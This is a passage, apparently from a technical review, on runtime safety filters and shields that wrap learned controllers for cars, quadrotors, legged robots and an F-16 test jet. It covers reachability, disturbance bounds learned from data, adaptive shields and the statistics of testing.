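This is too short to count on the car stopping from racing speed, so the terminal set consists of states close to steady driving along the centre line. Tearle and colleagues computed one linear controller and one ellipsoid of states around the steady motion, using 21 track curvatures that covered bends in both directions. They then searched from 1,000 random starting points for a state from which the car would leave the ellipsoid, and found none.

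When a human driver steering by joystick deliberately missed corners and swerved towards the wall, the filter kept the car on the track. Next, a neural network learned to drive by imitating an expert controller. The filter intervened at several places on each lap in the first round of training, but by the fifth round it made almost no major corrections.

However, recursive feasibility does not prove that this car would never have left the track. The terminal set is safe only while the curvature stays constant, but the curvature changes abruptly where straights meet bends. The designers also made the track limits and the terminal constraint soft so that the solver would always return a solution. The experiment does show that the method is fast enough and works well in practice.

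Later work has moved to walking robots. In *Geometry-Aware Predictive Safety Filters on Humanoids* (2025), a person steered a G1 humanoid among obstacles for 100 seconds. The filter turned the person's commands into safe velocities, and a learned walking controller carried them out. One gap was too narrow for the robot in its normal orientation. A wrapper that could only stop the robot would have kept it from passing, but this filter planned a turn that lined the robot's wide side up with the passage, and the robot walked through.

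### When should the fallback take over?

Optimization takes a lot of computation, so many wrappers simulate a fixed fallback controller instead. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) puts three such methods into one notation and compares the states in which each does not intervene.

A **backup CBF** is a control barrier function built by simulating the fallback controller from the current state. Its value h is the smallest safety margin along the simulated path, including the margin by which the path ends inside the terminal set. The wrapper never executes the fallback controller. It leaves the learner's action unchanged if that action keeps these margins from falling too fast, and otherwise picks the closest action that does.

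**Model Predictive Shielding** simulates one step of the learner followed by the fallback controller. If the simulated machine reaches the terminal set safely, the wrapper allows the learner's action. Otherwise, the fallback controller acts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) builds the fallback from two policies. For a running robot, a recovery policy brings it to a halt and an equilibrium policy keeps it standing. With only the equilibrium policy, the robot could never leave its standing position.

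The recovery policy can be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, with no guarantee of its own. Since the wrapper simulates every recovery before relying on it, a poor recovery policy makes the wrapper more conservative but not less safe. Bastani treats a check that runs out of time as a failed check, which is safe because the previous check has already shown that the fallback works from the current state. The robot does not have to stop after an intervention, because the learner resumes as soon as its action passes.

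**gatekeeper** tries many switching times, up to a search horizon of several seconds. For each one, it checks whether the machine could follow the learner until then and switch safely to the fallback. If any of these times works, it chooses the latest and does not override the learner.

Gatekeeper tries several periods, including a single step, so it accepts every state that Model Predictive Shielding accepts. It also accepts a state if Backup CBF does not change the learner's action there or in any safe state nearby, because the learner can then run for a moment without leaving the region from which the fallback works. This argument does not hold on the edge of that region, and Kim and colleagues make no claim about those states.

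Switching to the fallback later can be safe even when switching earlier isn't. In one simulation, a car drives along a clear lane with another vehicle in the next lane, and the fallback is to move to an empty lane beyond that vehicle. As the car approaches the other vehicle, it reaches the last moment when it can still cross in front. Model Predictive Shielding predicts that the fallback will be unavailable one step later, so it changes lanes immediately. The gatekeeper algorithm calculates that the car can drive straight for six seconds and then change lanes safely, so it doesn't intervene.

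In the other simulation, a robot must travel down a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot's fallback is to hide in a side pocket or, if it has reached the goal, to stay there. The table gives averages over five runs of each scenario.

| | Backup CBF | Model Predictive Shielding | gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway: steps left to the learner's controller | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
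| Hallway: goal reached | no | no | yes |
| Hallway: computing time | 10.3 ms | 1.3 ms | 10.9 ms, or 1.3 ms in parallel |
| Highway: steps left to the learner's controller | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Highway: computing time | 27.9 ms | 2.6 ms | 3.6 ms, or 3.0 ms in parallel |

The proofs are more persuasive than these percentages, because Dimitra Panagou is an author of both the review and gatekeeper, waiting is an advantage in both scenarios, and the "learner" in each was a conventional controller. Using a conventional controller matters because gatekeeper has to predict what the controller inside the wrapper will do for seconds ahead, while Model Predictive Shielding needs only its next action. A learner that explores at random or updates its policy during those seconds will depart from the prediction, and the check will no longer cover what the machine does.

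### Computing load and horizon

Looking up V in a table takes almost no time, while simulating one rescue takes time proportional to the number of steps, as Bastani notes. But simulation copes better with a changing environment because it can use the latest positions of obstacles. A wrapper computed in advance must either treat those positions as extra state variables or be recomputed when the obstacles move.

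Optimizing a plan while the system runs is slower than using a filter learned in advance, but the learned filter relies on an approximate safe set. The delivery robot in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) ran its predictive planners at 20 steps per second and a barrier function learned in advance at 200. The robot completed all ten obstacle courses when the learned filter was applied to the output of one of these planners, while the best planner without a filter completed seven. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a filter learned in advance took about 3 milliseconds per step in a real car and slowed the car before a bend that the human driver was about to miss.

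The horizon limits how much of the safe set a wrapper can use. If the car's wrapper plans only 1.5 seconds ahead and the plan must end with the car parked, the wrapper would block any speed above 7.5 m/s, even on an empty road, because the car can't lose more speed than that in 1.5 seconds. A larger terminal set allows a shorter plan. If the set contains every state below 5 m/s with enough room to stop, a car at 10 m/s needs a plan of one second instead of two. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between computation done in advance and computation done on board. At one extreme, the terminal set is the whole safe set, the plan shrinks to a single point, and the wrapper is again one computed in advance.

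A short horizon can also leave a machine safe but stuck. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, simulated parking with a policy that proposes four possible goals. A standard filter followed only the top-ranked goal. On an open layout, it stalled with a one-second horizon but succeeded in all 50 runs with a two-second horizon. When a wall blocked the top-ranked goal, it failed in all 50 runs even with the longer horizon, because it kept to a route that the car could not complete. A filter that considered all four goals in one optimization succeeded in 99 of 100 runs across both layouts. The simulated car could stop within a single time step, so collisions were comparatively easy to avoid and the test mostly measured progress.

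Looking further ahead can make a robot less safe if the plan takes too long to compute. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) puts a predictive filter around the learned walking policy of a Go2, a four-legged robot. The policy takes desired footholds as input and runs 50 times a second. The filter simulates the next few footsteps with full physics and, if it predicts a collision, searches for better footholds about three times a second. In simulation, planning eight footsteps ahead instead of four raised the number of time steps in contact with an obstacle from about 31 to between 40 and 43. The longer plans took 0.6 to 0.8 seconds to compute instead of about 0.2, and by then the robot had moved on. All the runs on the real robot succeeded, with both six and eight footsteps, but the filter penalizes collisions heavily instead of strictly ruling them out and has no formal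 guarantee.

A robot can combine a slow, predictive filter with a fast one. In *Layered Safety* (2026), experimenters rolled up to three dodgeballs at a Go2 robot, at up to 1.5 m/s. The predictive filter alone failed because it updated too slowly. The fast filter alone failed because it did not look ahead and its model ignored the limits on the robot's speed. Running the two in sequence gave the highest success rate in every experiment.

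All these methods rely on the model throughout the rescue. A single simulated path shows only what happens if the model is right, whereas V already allows for the worst disturbance within the bound. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the prediction may become less accurate as the path gets longer.

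## How can a guarantee hold when the model is partly wrong?

The wet-road wrapper assumes that the car can brake at 4 m/s² or more, so at 10 m/s it starts braking 12.5 m from the wall. If worn tyres limit braking to 3 m/s², the car needs 16.7 m to stop and hits the wall at 5 m/s. The wrapper's proof is still valid, but it only applies to cars that can brake at 4 m/s² or more.

Assuming 3 m/s² from the start would make the wrapper more conservative, but the car would still crash on ice. The alternative is to measure how far the real machine departs from its model and adjust the bound to match. How much protection this gives depends on the kind of guarantee.

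### Three kinds of guarantee

A robust guarantee holds for every disturbance within a bound, regardless of the disturbance's probability. The value function V from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives such a guarantee.

Under a probabilistic guarantee, the machine stays safe with at least a given probability p, such as 95 percent. As Wabersich and colleagues explain, designers usually build this kind of guarantee on top of a robust one. They use data to find a bound that contains the model's error with probability at least p, then make the wrapper robust to every error within that bound. The machine stays safe whenever the bound holds, so it stays safe with probability at least p. This requires the bound to hold at every state the machine might reach, which is much harder to ensure than at a single state.

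With a third kind of guarantee, the machine never fails as long as certain assumptions hold. For example, the water tank's shield guarantees that the tank never overflows if water flows in and out at the assumed rates. A robust guarantee is the special case in which the main assumption is a bound, but assumptions can take other forms. A designer may assume that the strength of the brakes is unknown but constant, that an approaching aircraft follows known avoidance rules, or that the aircraft may do anything.

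Many practical wrappers have no guarantee. Wabersich and colleagues describe designs in which engineers correct the model with data, do not bound the remaining error, and tighten the safety limits by hand until the violations stop.

Gurriet (2020), in *Applied Safety Critical Control*, points out that every guarantee ultimately depends on experiment. A model is valid if the machine's real motion is always among the motions the model permits. Only measurements can check this, and they give limited confidence. So even a theorem that doesn't involve probability can only show that a real machine is probably safe.

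Gurriet's simulations of a pendulum also show that a bound on one source of error does not protect against another. The wrapper allowed for a motor up to 20 percent stronger or weaker than in the model, and it kept the pendulum within its limits for every motor strength tried in that range. This allowance made the safe set smaller, and a wider range shrank it further. But when the controller could act only ten times a second, a wrapper that allowed for motor strength alone let the pendulum leave the safe set. A version that also accounted for the delay between commands kept it inside.

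### Learning the disturbance bound from data

Fisac and colleagues let the machine learn its own disturbance bound while it operates. They split the dynamics into a known part and an unknown error d(x), which depends on the state. For a quadrotor moving straight up and down, the model is

vertical acceleration = k·u + k₀ − 9.8 + d(x),

where u is the thrust command, between 0 and 1, and x consists of the altitude and the vertical speed. They found the constants k and k₀ by putting the vehicle on a scale and running its motors. The term d(x) stands for all the forces that the model omits.

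At each moment of flight, the computer measures d, the observed acceleration minus the predicted one. These measurements are noisy because the computer estimates the acceleration from how the state changes between readings. In an example from Wabersich and colleagues that uses Segway data, taking simple differences between readings produced nearly twice as much accumulated error as smoothing the readings first. But smoothing also removes real, rapid changes, so some error always remains.

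A Gaussian process turns the measurements into an estimate of d at every state, including states the machine has not visited. The designer first chooses a kernel, a function that sets how closely the errors at two states are related. The usual choice makes the relation fade smoothly with distance. Given the data, the Gaussian process returns a mean d̄(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each state. The standard deviation is small near the measurements and grows away from them. The disturbance bound at x is then the interval

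[d̄(x) − zσ(x), d̄(x) + zσ(x)],

with z = 1.96 for 95 percent.

Suppose the model predicts that the car brakes at 5 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² before any measurements. The interval for the braking rate is about 4 to 6 m/s², so the wrapper must allow 12.4 m to stop from 10 m/s. After some braking tests, the estimate is 4.5 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². The interval is now 4.3 to 4.7 m/s², and the wrapper allows 11.6 m. The learner has gained 80 cm of room, although the brakes turned out to be weaker than the model predicted.

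The computer calculates this interval at every point of the grid and solves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation again, using the new intervals instead of the designer's bound. This gives a new value function, a new safe set and a new fallback controller. Fisac and colleagues proved that a set that is safe for one bound is also safe for any narrower bound inside it. So if the data only narrow the bound, the old safe set remains safe and the new one is at least as large.

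### Why 95 percent at each state is not 95 percent for a flight

The interval contains the true error with 95 percent probability at any one state, but a flight passes through many states. If the errors at 25 states were independent, the chance that all 25 intervals contained the true error would be 0.95²⁵, or about 28 percent. To raise that chance to 95 percent, each interval would need to contain the true error with about 99.8 percent probability, which would make it 57 percent wider.

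Errors at neighbouring states are correlated, and the Gaussian process accounts for this. If the quadrotor's motors are slightly weak at an altitude of 1 m, they are probably slightly weak at 1.1 m too. In the extreme case, the error is the same everywhere, so all 25 intervals are right or wrong together, and the probability that they are all right is 95 percent. Real cases lie between this and full independence. If the flight covers five regions, each with an independent, nearly constant error, the probability is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. The number of such regions depends on the kernel, so the guarantee for the whole flight depends on a choice the designer made before seeing most of the data.

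A wrong interval endangers the car only if the brakes are weaker than the interval allows. If only these errors count, the chance of having none across 25 independent states rises from 28 to 53 percent.

Wabersich and colleagues acknowledge that the usual value of z gives the stated probability at each state but not necessarily for the function as a whole. Choosing a larger value that covers the whole function usually requires extra knowledge, such as a limit on how fast the error can change from one state to the next, and such values are sometimes too conservative to use.

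### Checking the bound in flight

Recomputing the safe set takes seconds or minutes, and in that time the machine may collect data that contradict the bound it relies on. Fisac and colleagues therefore also have the wrapper take over when new measurements make the bound too doubtful, not just at the edge of the safe set. They describe two tests for this, which they call global and local.

**The global test** requires the bound to be right throughout only one contour, which is a set of states with the same value of V. For example, the states where the car has exactly one metre to spare form the contour V = 1. A car with more room than that has to pass through one of these states before it can hit the wall. If the bound is right at all of them, the fallback controller can stop the car from getting any closer. The same is true of the contour at V = 0.5, or at any other value from zero up to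 the present one.

The global safety confidence, γ(x), is the probability that such a contour exists, given all the data so far. When it falls to a threshold γ₀, the fallback controller takes over. With probability γ₀, a reliable contour still exists at that moment and the machine stays safe for all time. The machine may stay safe even without one, since the real error may not push it towards failure.

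No computer can calculate γ(x) exactly, because each contour contains infinitely many states. Fisac and colleagues propose checking a sample of states on several contours, but the numerical methods they cite can handle only about 25 states at once, too few for a useful estimate when spread over several contours. They therefore take each contour separately, with about 25 states on each, and use the highest probability found. This errs on the safe side by underestimating the chance that at least one contour is reliable, though the sample may still miss a bad state between the chosen ones. The calculation is also slow for a small onboard computer.

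**The local test** checks only the present state, x. The local safety confidence, λ(x), is the probability, given all the data so far, that the interval at x contains the true error. The wrapper executes the learner's action only while V(x) > 0 and λ(x) is above the threshold λ₀.

Just after a recomputation, λ is 95 percent everywhere. Suppose new measurements then move the estimated error by one standard deviation while the spread stays the same. The probability that the old interval contains the true error falls to about 83 percent. If the estimate moves to the edge of the interval, the probability falls to 50 percent.

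The local test is fast, but its guarantee is much weaker. It guarantees only that, at the moment of the check, the fallback controller keeps V from falling with probability at least λ(x). The bound may be wrong at the next state, so the guarantee does not cover the rest of the flight. Fisac and colleagues call the test a useful heuristic for keeping the machine out of unfamiliar regions. It guarantees lasting safety if a reliable contour exists, but it does not check whether one does.

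After either test triggers an intervention, the learner regains control once confidence recovers. Confidence can recover because the machine has moved to a region where the model fits better, or because new data support the old bound. The designer chooses the probability for the intervals and the threshold for stepping in. Wide intervals can leave the safe set empty. A threshold close to 95 percent makes the wrapper react to small deviations, while a low one lets the machine fly further on a bound that is probably wrong.

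### The three quadrotor experiments

Fisac and colleagues tested the method on quadrotors that had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. The learner controlled only vertical motion and used a policy-gradient algorithm, which adjusts the controller's weights after each stretch of flight. Motion-capture cameras measured the state.

The first experiment tested the basic wrapper, with a fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s² on the model's error and no online validation. The target altitude switched between 1.5 m and 0.1 m. All the learner's weights started at zero, so it first let the quadrotor fall. At the edge of the safe set, the wrapper applied full thrust, and the vehicle came to hover just above the floor. For a while, control switched rapidly between the wrapper and the learner, which slowed learning. After about 40 seconds, the learner climbed towards the target. The vehicle never crashed,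 and by 60 seconds it was roughly following the target, with the wrapper intervening only during fast descents.

**Updating the safe set in flight.** The second experiment began with the same bound and a hand-tuned controller, but this time the bound could change. After 10 seconds, the computer fitted a Gaussian process to the data, and about two seconds later it had a new safe set. This set was too large because the bound learned from so little data was inaccurate. The quadrotor soon measured errors close to the edge of the new intervals. The local test triggered several interventions, which kept the vehicle away from the floor even though the target was there. A third safe set, based on 20 seconds of data, was larger than the first but smaller than the second. The learner went back to following the target, and low confidence triggered no further interventions.

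This experiment is the best argument for online validation, because the faulty bound came from the method itself. Without the local test, the learner could have flown into states that were safe only according to the second set. The whole flight stayed within the final safe set, although for much of the flight the computer had not yet calculated that set.

In the third experiment, a lighter quadrotor followed a slow up-and-down path with a fixed bound of ±2 m/s². After about 45 seconds, the experimenters switched on a fan on the floor, pointed sideways and slightly upwards. Without online validation, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. With online validation, the local test detected the mismatch as the quadrotor descended, and the wrapper kept the vehicle out of the airflow for the rest of the flight.

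The fan was a favourable case in one respect, because its effect grew as the quadrotor neared the floor. The first measurements in the moving air therefore gave a warning while there was still room to climb. The theory also assumes a limit on how quickly the error can change from one state to the next. A sudden gust at low altitude would give much less warning. The experiments also covered only two state variables and the local test, so they support the 95 percent figure only indirectly.

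Later work extended the framework to a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, flying a figure of eight through changing wind. According to Wabersich and colleagues, each update of the safe set took 206.6 seconds on average, even with several techniques to speed it up. Online validation kept the vehicle out of the windy area until the update was ready. Weekly and Bayen's fast solver could shorten the wait for models with few variables. They propose testing it in future work on a robot whose disturbances change during a mission.

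The cameras also gave the quadrotor an almost perfect measurement of its state, which a robot outdoors does not have. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) adds the uncertainty of the state estimate to the variables of the game and treats unexpected sensor readings as another bounded opponent. The states it certifies are safe with a chosen probability, even though the robot has only an estimate of its state.

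### Preparing for changes in advance

A computer can also do the slow work before the flight, by preparing value functions for many conditions, and then choose among them as the machine moves. *From Space to Time* (Tonkens, Yip and colleagues, 2025) showed that the obvious method, measuring the wind and looking up the value function for that strength, can fail badly because each value function is computed for wind that stays constant. A drone descending between buildings may find calm air at the top and strong wind at the bottom.

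SPACE2TIME prepares value functions for different rates at which the wind might increase. In flight, the drone estimates the present wind and how fast it is changing along the drone's path. The wrapper then treats the wind as increasing at that rate until it reaches the maximum for the area. Suppose this maximum corresponds to a disturbance of 2 m/s², and the present disturbance is 0.5 m/s² and growing by 0.5 m/s² every second. The wind could reach its maximum in three seconds. The wrapper permits only actions after which the drone can still return within that time to a region that is safe in any wind up to the maximum, such as the open air above the buildings.

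In simulation, a drone with four state variables tried to reach ten goals in each of 50 randomized wind fields. It controlled its motors 40 times a second but measured the wind only four times a second. The table shows the share of flights with a safety violation and the average closest distance to the goals.

| Assumption about the wind | Value function | Flights with a violation | Distance to goals |
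|---|---|---|---|
| Stays as it is now | grid | 96% | 1.09 |
| Strongest possible everywhere | grid | 0% | 1.95 |
| Increases at the measured rate | grid | 2% | 0.78 |
| Stays as it is now | neural network | 90% | 1.19 |
| Increases at the measured rate | neural network | 34% | 1.02 |

The worst-case wrapper never failed, but the drone often stayed in the region where it had started. SPACE2TIME got closer to the goals than either alternative and violated safety in one flight out of 50 when it used exact value functions. With a neural network in place of the grid, it failed in a third of the flights. Tonkens and colleagues attribute most of these failures to errors in the network, since many happened outside the windy areas. In tests with a real drone, SPACE2TIME completed all five flights, while the drone crashed in four out of five with the simpler lookup. The experimenters simulated wind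 in these tests by adding its effect to the drone's position readings.

A wrapper can also take the conditions as extra inputs. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single value function for an eight-variable vehicle model, with inputs that include road friction, the size of the disturbance and the shape of the nearby track boundary. When the wrapper was run on a full-scale car close to the limit of its grip, lap times differed by only 3.1 percent among three versions of the value function. The wrapper still needs an accurate friction estimate, and one that is too high leads to the same crash as in the worn-tyre example.

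Some robots use a neural network as their model to predict what will happen next, so nobody can write down a physical disturbance such as wind or friction. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) perturbs the network's predictions and sets the size of the perturbations from data, so the designer doesn't have to supply a bound.

### Adaptive shields from parametric proofs

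In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) avoid recomputation by proving a wrapper safe once, with symbols in place of the unknown numbers, then filling in the numbers while the machine is running.

The main example is a train that must stop before a given point on the track. In the simplest version, the shield applies the same rule as the car's wrapper. The designer uses a proof assistant to prove this rule safe in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that control moving machines.

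In the adaptive version, the train does not respond exactly as commanded. A command u produces an acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. If θ is at least θ_low and φ is at most φ_high, then full braking at a commanded rate B slows the train at a rate of at least

θ_low·B − φ_high.

The proof holds for any values of these bounds, provided they are true. In this example, the car has B = 5 m/s² and φ = 0. If the designer knows only that θ is at least 0.6, they can count on braking of 3 m/s² and must allow 16.7 m to stop from 10 m/s. Once measurements show that θ is at least 0.8, this distance drops to 12.5 m, and with a lower bound of 0.9 it is 11.1 m. Each update replaces one number in a formula, so it takes almost no time.

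The measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being false. Feng and colleagues manage this risk with a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the designer will accept. Each update uses up part of the budget, so a budget of 10⁻⁶ allows 100 updates that each have a 10⁻⁸ chance of being wrong. The chance that any of them is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the errors are correlated. The guarantee therefore covers the entire run, which 95 percent intervals at each state do not. When the budget is used up, the shield stops updating and keeps its current bounds.

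Such small probabilities need large margins. If the acceleration measurements have a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², a bound from one measurement with a 10⁻⁸ chance of error needs a margin of 2.8 m/s². Averaging 100 measurements cuts this to 0.28 m/s². But when the unknown varies along the track, as a slope does, averaging can add error, because older measurements were taken further back, where the slope may have been different. The best balance depends on the track and the sensor, so the learner is allowed to decide when to use the budget and which measurements to combine. It has to decide before it sees their values, and it may not reuse a measurement in a later update. Otherwise it could pick readings that happen to favour a looser shield, and the stated probabilities would be wrong.

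Feng and colleagues tested the shields in four simulated tasks, one of which had two kinds of track. Learners without a shield crashed between 94 and 987 times on average during training, while those with a shield never crashed. Learners also performed better with adaptive shields than with fixed ones in every task. On the varied tracks, the train scored 9.1 with an adaptive shield, 5.8 with a fixed one and between 9.5 and 10 with none. In another task, a robot with a lamp had to find a bridge over a river in the dark. It never learned to cross with a fixed shield, but with an adaptive one it learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge.

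The absence of crashes is good evidence that the software does what the proofs require. It is weak evidence about real trains, because the simulated environments were built to satisfy the assumptions. Designers also need more skill than they do for a Gaussian process. The four case studies produced 32 statements to prove. Of these, 27 needed little or no human help, and the other five took an expert up to an hour each.

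In return, the assumptions are easier to inspect. Feng and colleagues object that a Gaussian process's assumptions are hidden in the kernel, where experiments can hardly test them. An engineer can at least examine a claim such as "the slope changes by at most this much per metre". But the method has no equivalent of the test that saved the quadrotor from the fan. It can only tighten its bounds on constants during a run, so if the brakes overheat and θ falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the shield keeps using 0.9, starts to brake 11.1 m from the wall, and the car hits it at almost 6 m/s.

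## How is a claim of high confidence tested?

When the car's brakes overheat, the adaptive shield fails even though its proof contains no mistake. Every such proof depends on assumptions about the real machine, and engineers have to check these separately. There are usually four:

- The model covers everything the real machine can do.
- The measured state is correct. If the sensor puts the wall a metre further away than it is, the wrapper brakes a metre too late and the car hits the wall at 3.2 m/s.
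- The software carries out the mathematics correctly and on time.
- The machine is in the safe set when the wrapper comes on.

Testing a claim of high confidence starts with the model. Krasowski and colleagues write that methods with hard guarantees do not apply without a model that covers everything relevant to safety.

### Checking the assumptions

Conformance testing compares the model with recordings of the real machine. A model is reachset conformant if every recorded outcome lies within the range the model predicts for the same commands. If the car's model allows braking rates between 4 and 6 m/s², one second of full braking from 10 m/s should leave a speed between 4 and 6 m/s. If a test run ends at 6.3 m/s, the car braked at only 3.7 m/s² and the model does not conform. The engineer can widen the range to include 3.7 m/s², which raises the stopping distance the wrapper must allow from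 12.5 m to 13.5 m.

*Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) automates this widening for robots whose motion changes abruptly when they touch objects. A model fitted to one short recording also covered untested conditions, and with a little more testing it covered a different robot. This saves a lot of work, but measurements still give only limited confidence in a model, as Gurriet warns.

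Measurements also need to be checked. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the aviation standard for wrappers, includes an input manager, which compares independent measurements using known laws of motion. If the car's speedometer shows 10 m/s but the distance to the wall shrinks by 80 cm instead of 1 m in a tenth of a second, at least one of the sensors is wrong.

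Such checks are harder when a neural network finds the obstacles in camera or depth images. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) start with a network that draws boxes around objects. For each of about 400 environments where the objects' true positions are known, they calculate how much the boxes must grow to cover every object. Enlarging all boxes by a high enough value from these calculations keeps the share of new environments with a missed obstacle below a chosen limit.

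The boxes have to be large enough from every viewpoint in a fixed sample, not just on average along the robot's usual route. Larger boxes make the robot choose new routes, on which it sees objects from angles that the average didn't cover. In 100 simulated test environments, calibration by averages exceeded the permitted rate of missed obstacles at every setting tried, while worst-case calibration stayed within it. A learner keeps changing its routes, so a wrapper meant to work with any learner needs worst-case calibration. The guarantee still assumes that the obstacles stand still and that the robot knows its own position.

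It also assumes that nobody is tampering with the sensors. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which deals with learned control of mobile networks, points out that existing guarantees treat measurement error as either zero or random. An attacker who falsifies the measurements can raise the failure rate and, worse, may leave the wrapper unable to determine when to switch.

The learner can delay the wrapper if its neural network runs on the same computer and uses up the memory bandwidth the wrapper needs. Engineers can reserve bandwidth for the wrapper, as *Physical AI* notes, or give it its own processor. The starting condition is the easiest to enforce, since the wrapper can check the current state and keep the learner switched off until that state is in the safe set.

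Some of these checks have to continue while the machine runs. The online validation that kept the quadrotor away from the fan is one such monitor, and its designers chose the threshold. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes setting such thresholds by experiment. Testers would drive the system towards known failures and across verified safety boundaries, and record how the monitored quantities change as its behaviour becomes unsafe. A monitor that triggers too easily is also a problem, so *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that evaluations report false alarms, reaction time and the success rate of recoveries, along with safety margins and task success.

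### What failure-free runs can show

Suppose that each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5 percent, since any higher failure rate would make a clean record less likely than that. Solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So 300 runs without a failure support a claim that at most 1 percent of runs fail, and nothing stronger. A single failure among the n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

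The 100 collision-free crossings that Kim simulated at each of the gentler settings are therefore compatible with a collision rate of up to 3 percent. For the SPACE2TIME drone's five successful flights, the exact formula is needed and gives a bound of 45 percent. The same arithmetic applies to the calibration of perception. At the 99 percent confidence that Dixit and colleagues ask for, testing in 400 environments cannot establish that the rate of missed obstacles is below about 1.1 percent, however good the network is.

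Commercial aviation has a much stricter target. According to Hobbs and colleagues, regulators call a failure "extremely improbable" when its probability is about one in a billion flight hours, and they demand stringent evidence about any failure more likely than that. To support this rate by testing alone, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure, or a thousand aircraft flying day and night for about 340 years. It would have to start the testing again after any relevant change to the design.

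The runs also have to be independent and representative. A thousand control steps within one flight don't count as a thousand independent trials, because they share the same battery, weather and sensor errors. Three hundred laps on a dry track provide almost no evidence about safety in rain.

Ordinary training runs don't meet these conditions well. The policy changes after every update, so a clean record covers a mixture of old policies, and the next policy may take the machine into situations where the model is less accurate. A good learner also rarely triggers the wrapper. By the fifth round of training, the neural network that drove the model race car needed almost no major corrections, so its later laps mostly provided evidence about the network rather than the wrapper. If a wrapper has to intervene in only six of 300 clean runs, the upper bound on its failure rate is 39 percent per intervention,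 compared with 1 percent per run.

Testing is more efficient when it counts challenges, situations in which the learner would crash without the wrapper, rather than hours. If a learner faces one challenge every 100 hours and the wrapper fails in at most one of 10,000 challenges, together they crash at most once in a million hours. Confirming this in normal operation would take three million hours, but testers could instead stage 30,000 challenges. The calculation holds only if the staged challenges are at least as hard as the real ones and the learner does not start to cause challenges more often.

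### Attacking the wrapper

A wrapper's guarantee covers every action a controller might propose, so one controller that can force a failure is enough to refute it. Testers can look for such a controller by training a learner with the reward reversed, so that it scores points for crashes. They can also let an adversary pick any disturbance within the allowed bound. For the car, an adversary that always accelerates reaches the edge of the safe set on every run. A better one varies its speed and accelerates just after each check, when the wrapper will take longest to detect the change.

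If the adversary wins with a disturbance inside the bound, the safe set or the software is wrong. If it can win only with a stronger disturbance, the proof still holds, and the remaining question is whether the real world can produce that disturbance. If it never wins, the adversary may simply have been weak, and the 3/n rule then applies only to attacks by that adversary.

A strong adversary is difficult to train because the wrapper keeps changing the actions the adversary must respond to. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) first trains a disturbance policy against one controller, then trains it further on states and actions from a varied family of controllers, so that it learns a damaging response to almost any action. The wrapper uses this adversary to evaluate proposed actions, so if the adversary fails to find the worst disturbance, the wrapper will overestimate how safe an action is. The paper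 therefore warns that its theorems do not automatically extend to the learned networks.

The most demanding physical test so far used a human adversary. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report five flights in September 2024 with a wrapper on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to try out flight controls. The wrapper, Guardrails, calculates the safety margin h in the same way as a backup CBF, with a level 180-degree turn as the fallback manoeuvre. It then blends the pilot's command with the fallback command, giving the fallback a weight of

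λ = e^(−βh),

where β is a positive constant. (For negative h, λ stays at 1.) Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. At the edge of the safe set it reaches 1 and the fallback has full control.

The pilot had instructions to break the limits. In one test, the wrapper had to keep the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly above the upper limit and then below the lower one. In another, the pilot flew straight at an invisible boundary. The wrapper turned the jet parallel to it, and the pilot then spent about 25 seconds trying to roll back towards it. A ten-minute test combined this boundary with an altitude floor and a limit on g-force. The jet never crossed the boundary or either altitude limit, although it bobbed gently at the altitude limits as the pilot and wrapper gave opposing commands.

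The g-force limit held less well. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the jet exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues had capped the command at 4 g because, in the wrapper's model, the g-force approaches the commanded value smoothly and never passes it. The real actuators are more complicated, and the g-force overshot. This adversarial test revealed a failure of conformance. They point out that capping the command slightly below the limit would have fixed the problem.

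They nevertheless count all 14 test points as successes. The ASTM standard defines any violation of a predefined bound as a failure of the wrapper, so if 4 g was such a bound, some of the tests failed. The standard also separates the bound from the threshold at which the wrapper acts, which allows for a margin between the two that was missing here. Even 14 independent tests without a violation would only have put the failure rate under such attacks below 19 percent. The flights are much better evidence about the method's weak points than about its failure rate.

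### How aviation assesses wrappers

Aviation authorities traditionally want evidence that every safety-relevant component is sound before the aircraft flies. Nobody knows how to produce this evidence for a large neural network. The ASTM standard, written mainly for drones, offers run time assurance as an alternative. The learner, called a complex function in the standard, can remain unproven as long as there is evidence that the input manager, safety monitor, switch and fallback controller are sound. How rigorous that evidence must be depends on a separate safety assessment of the aircraft.

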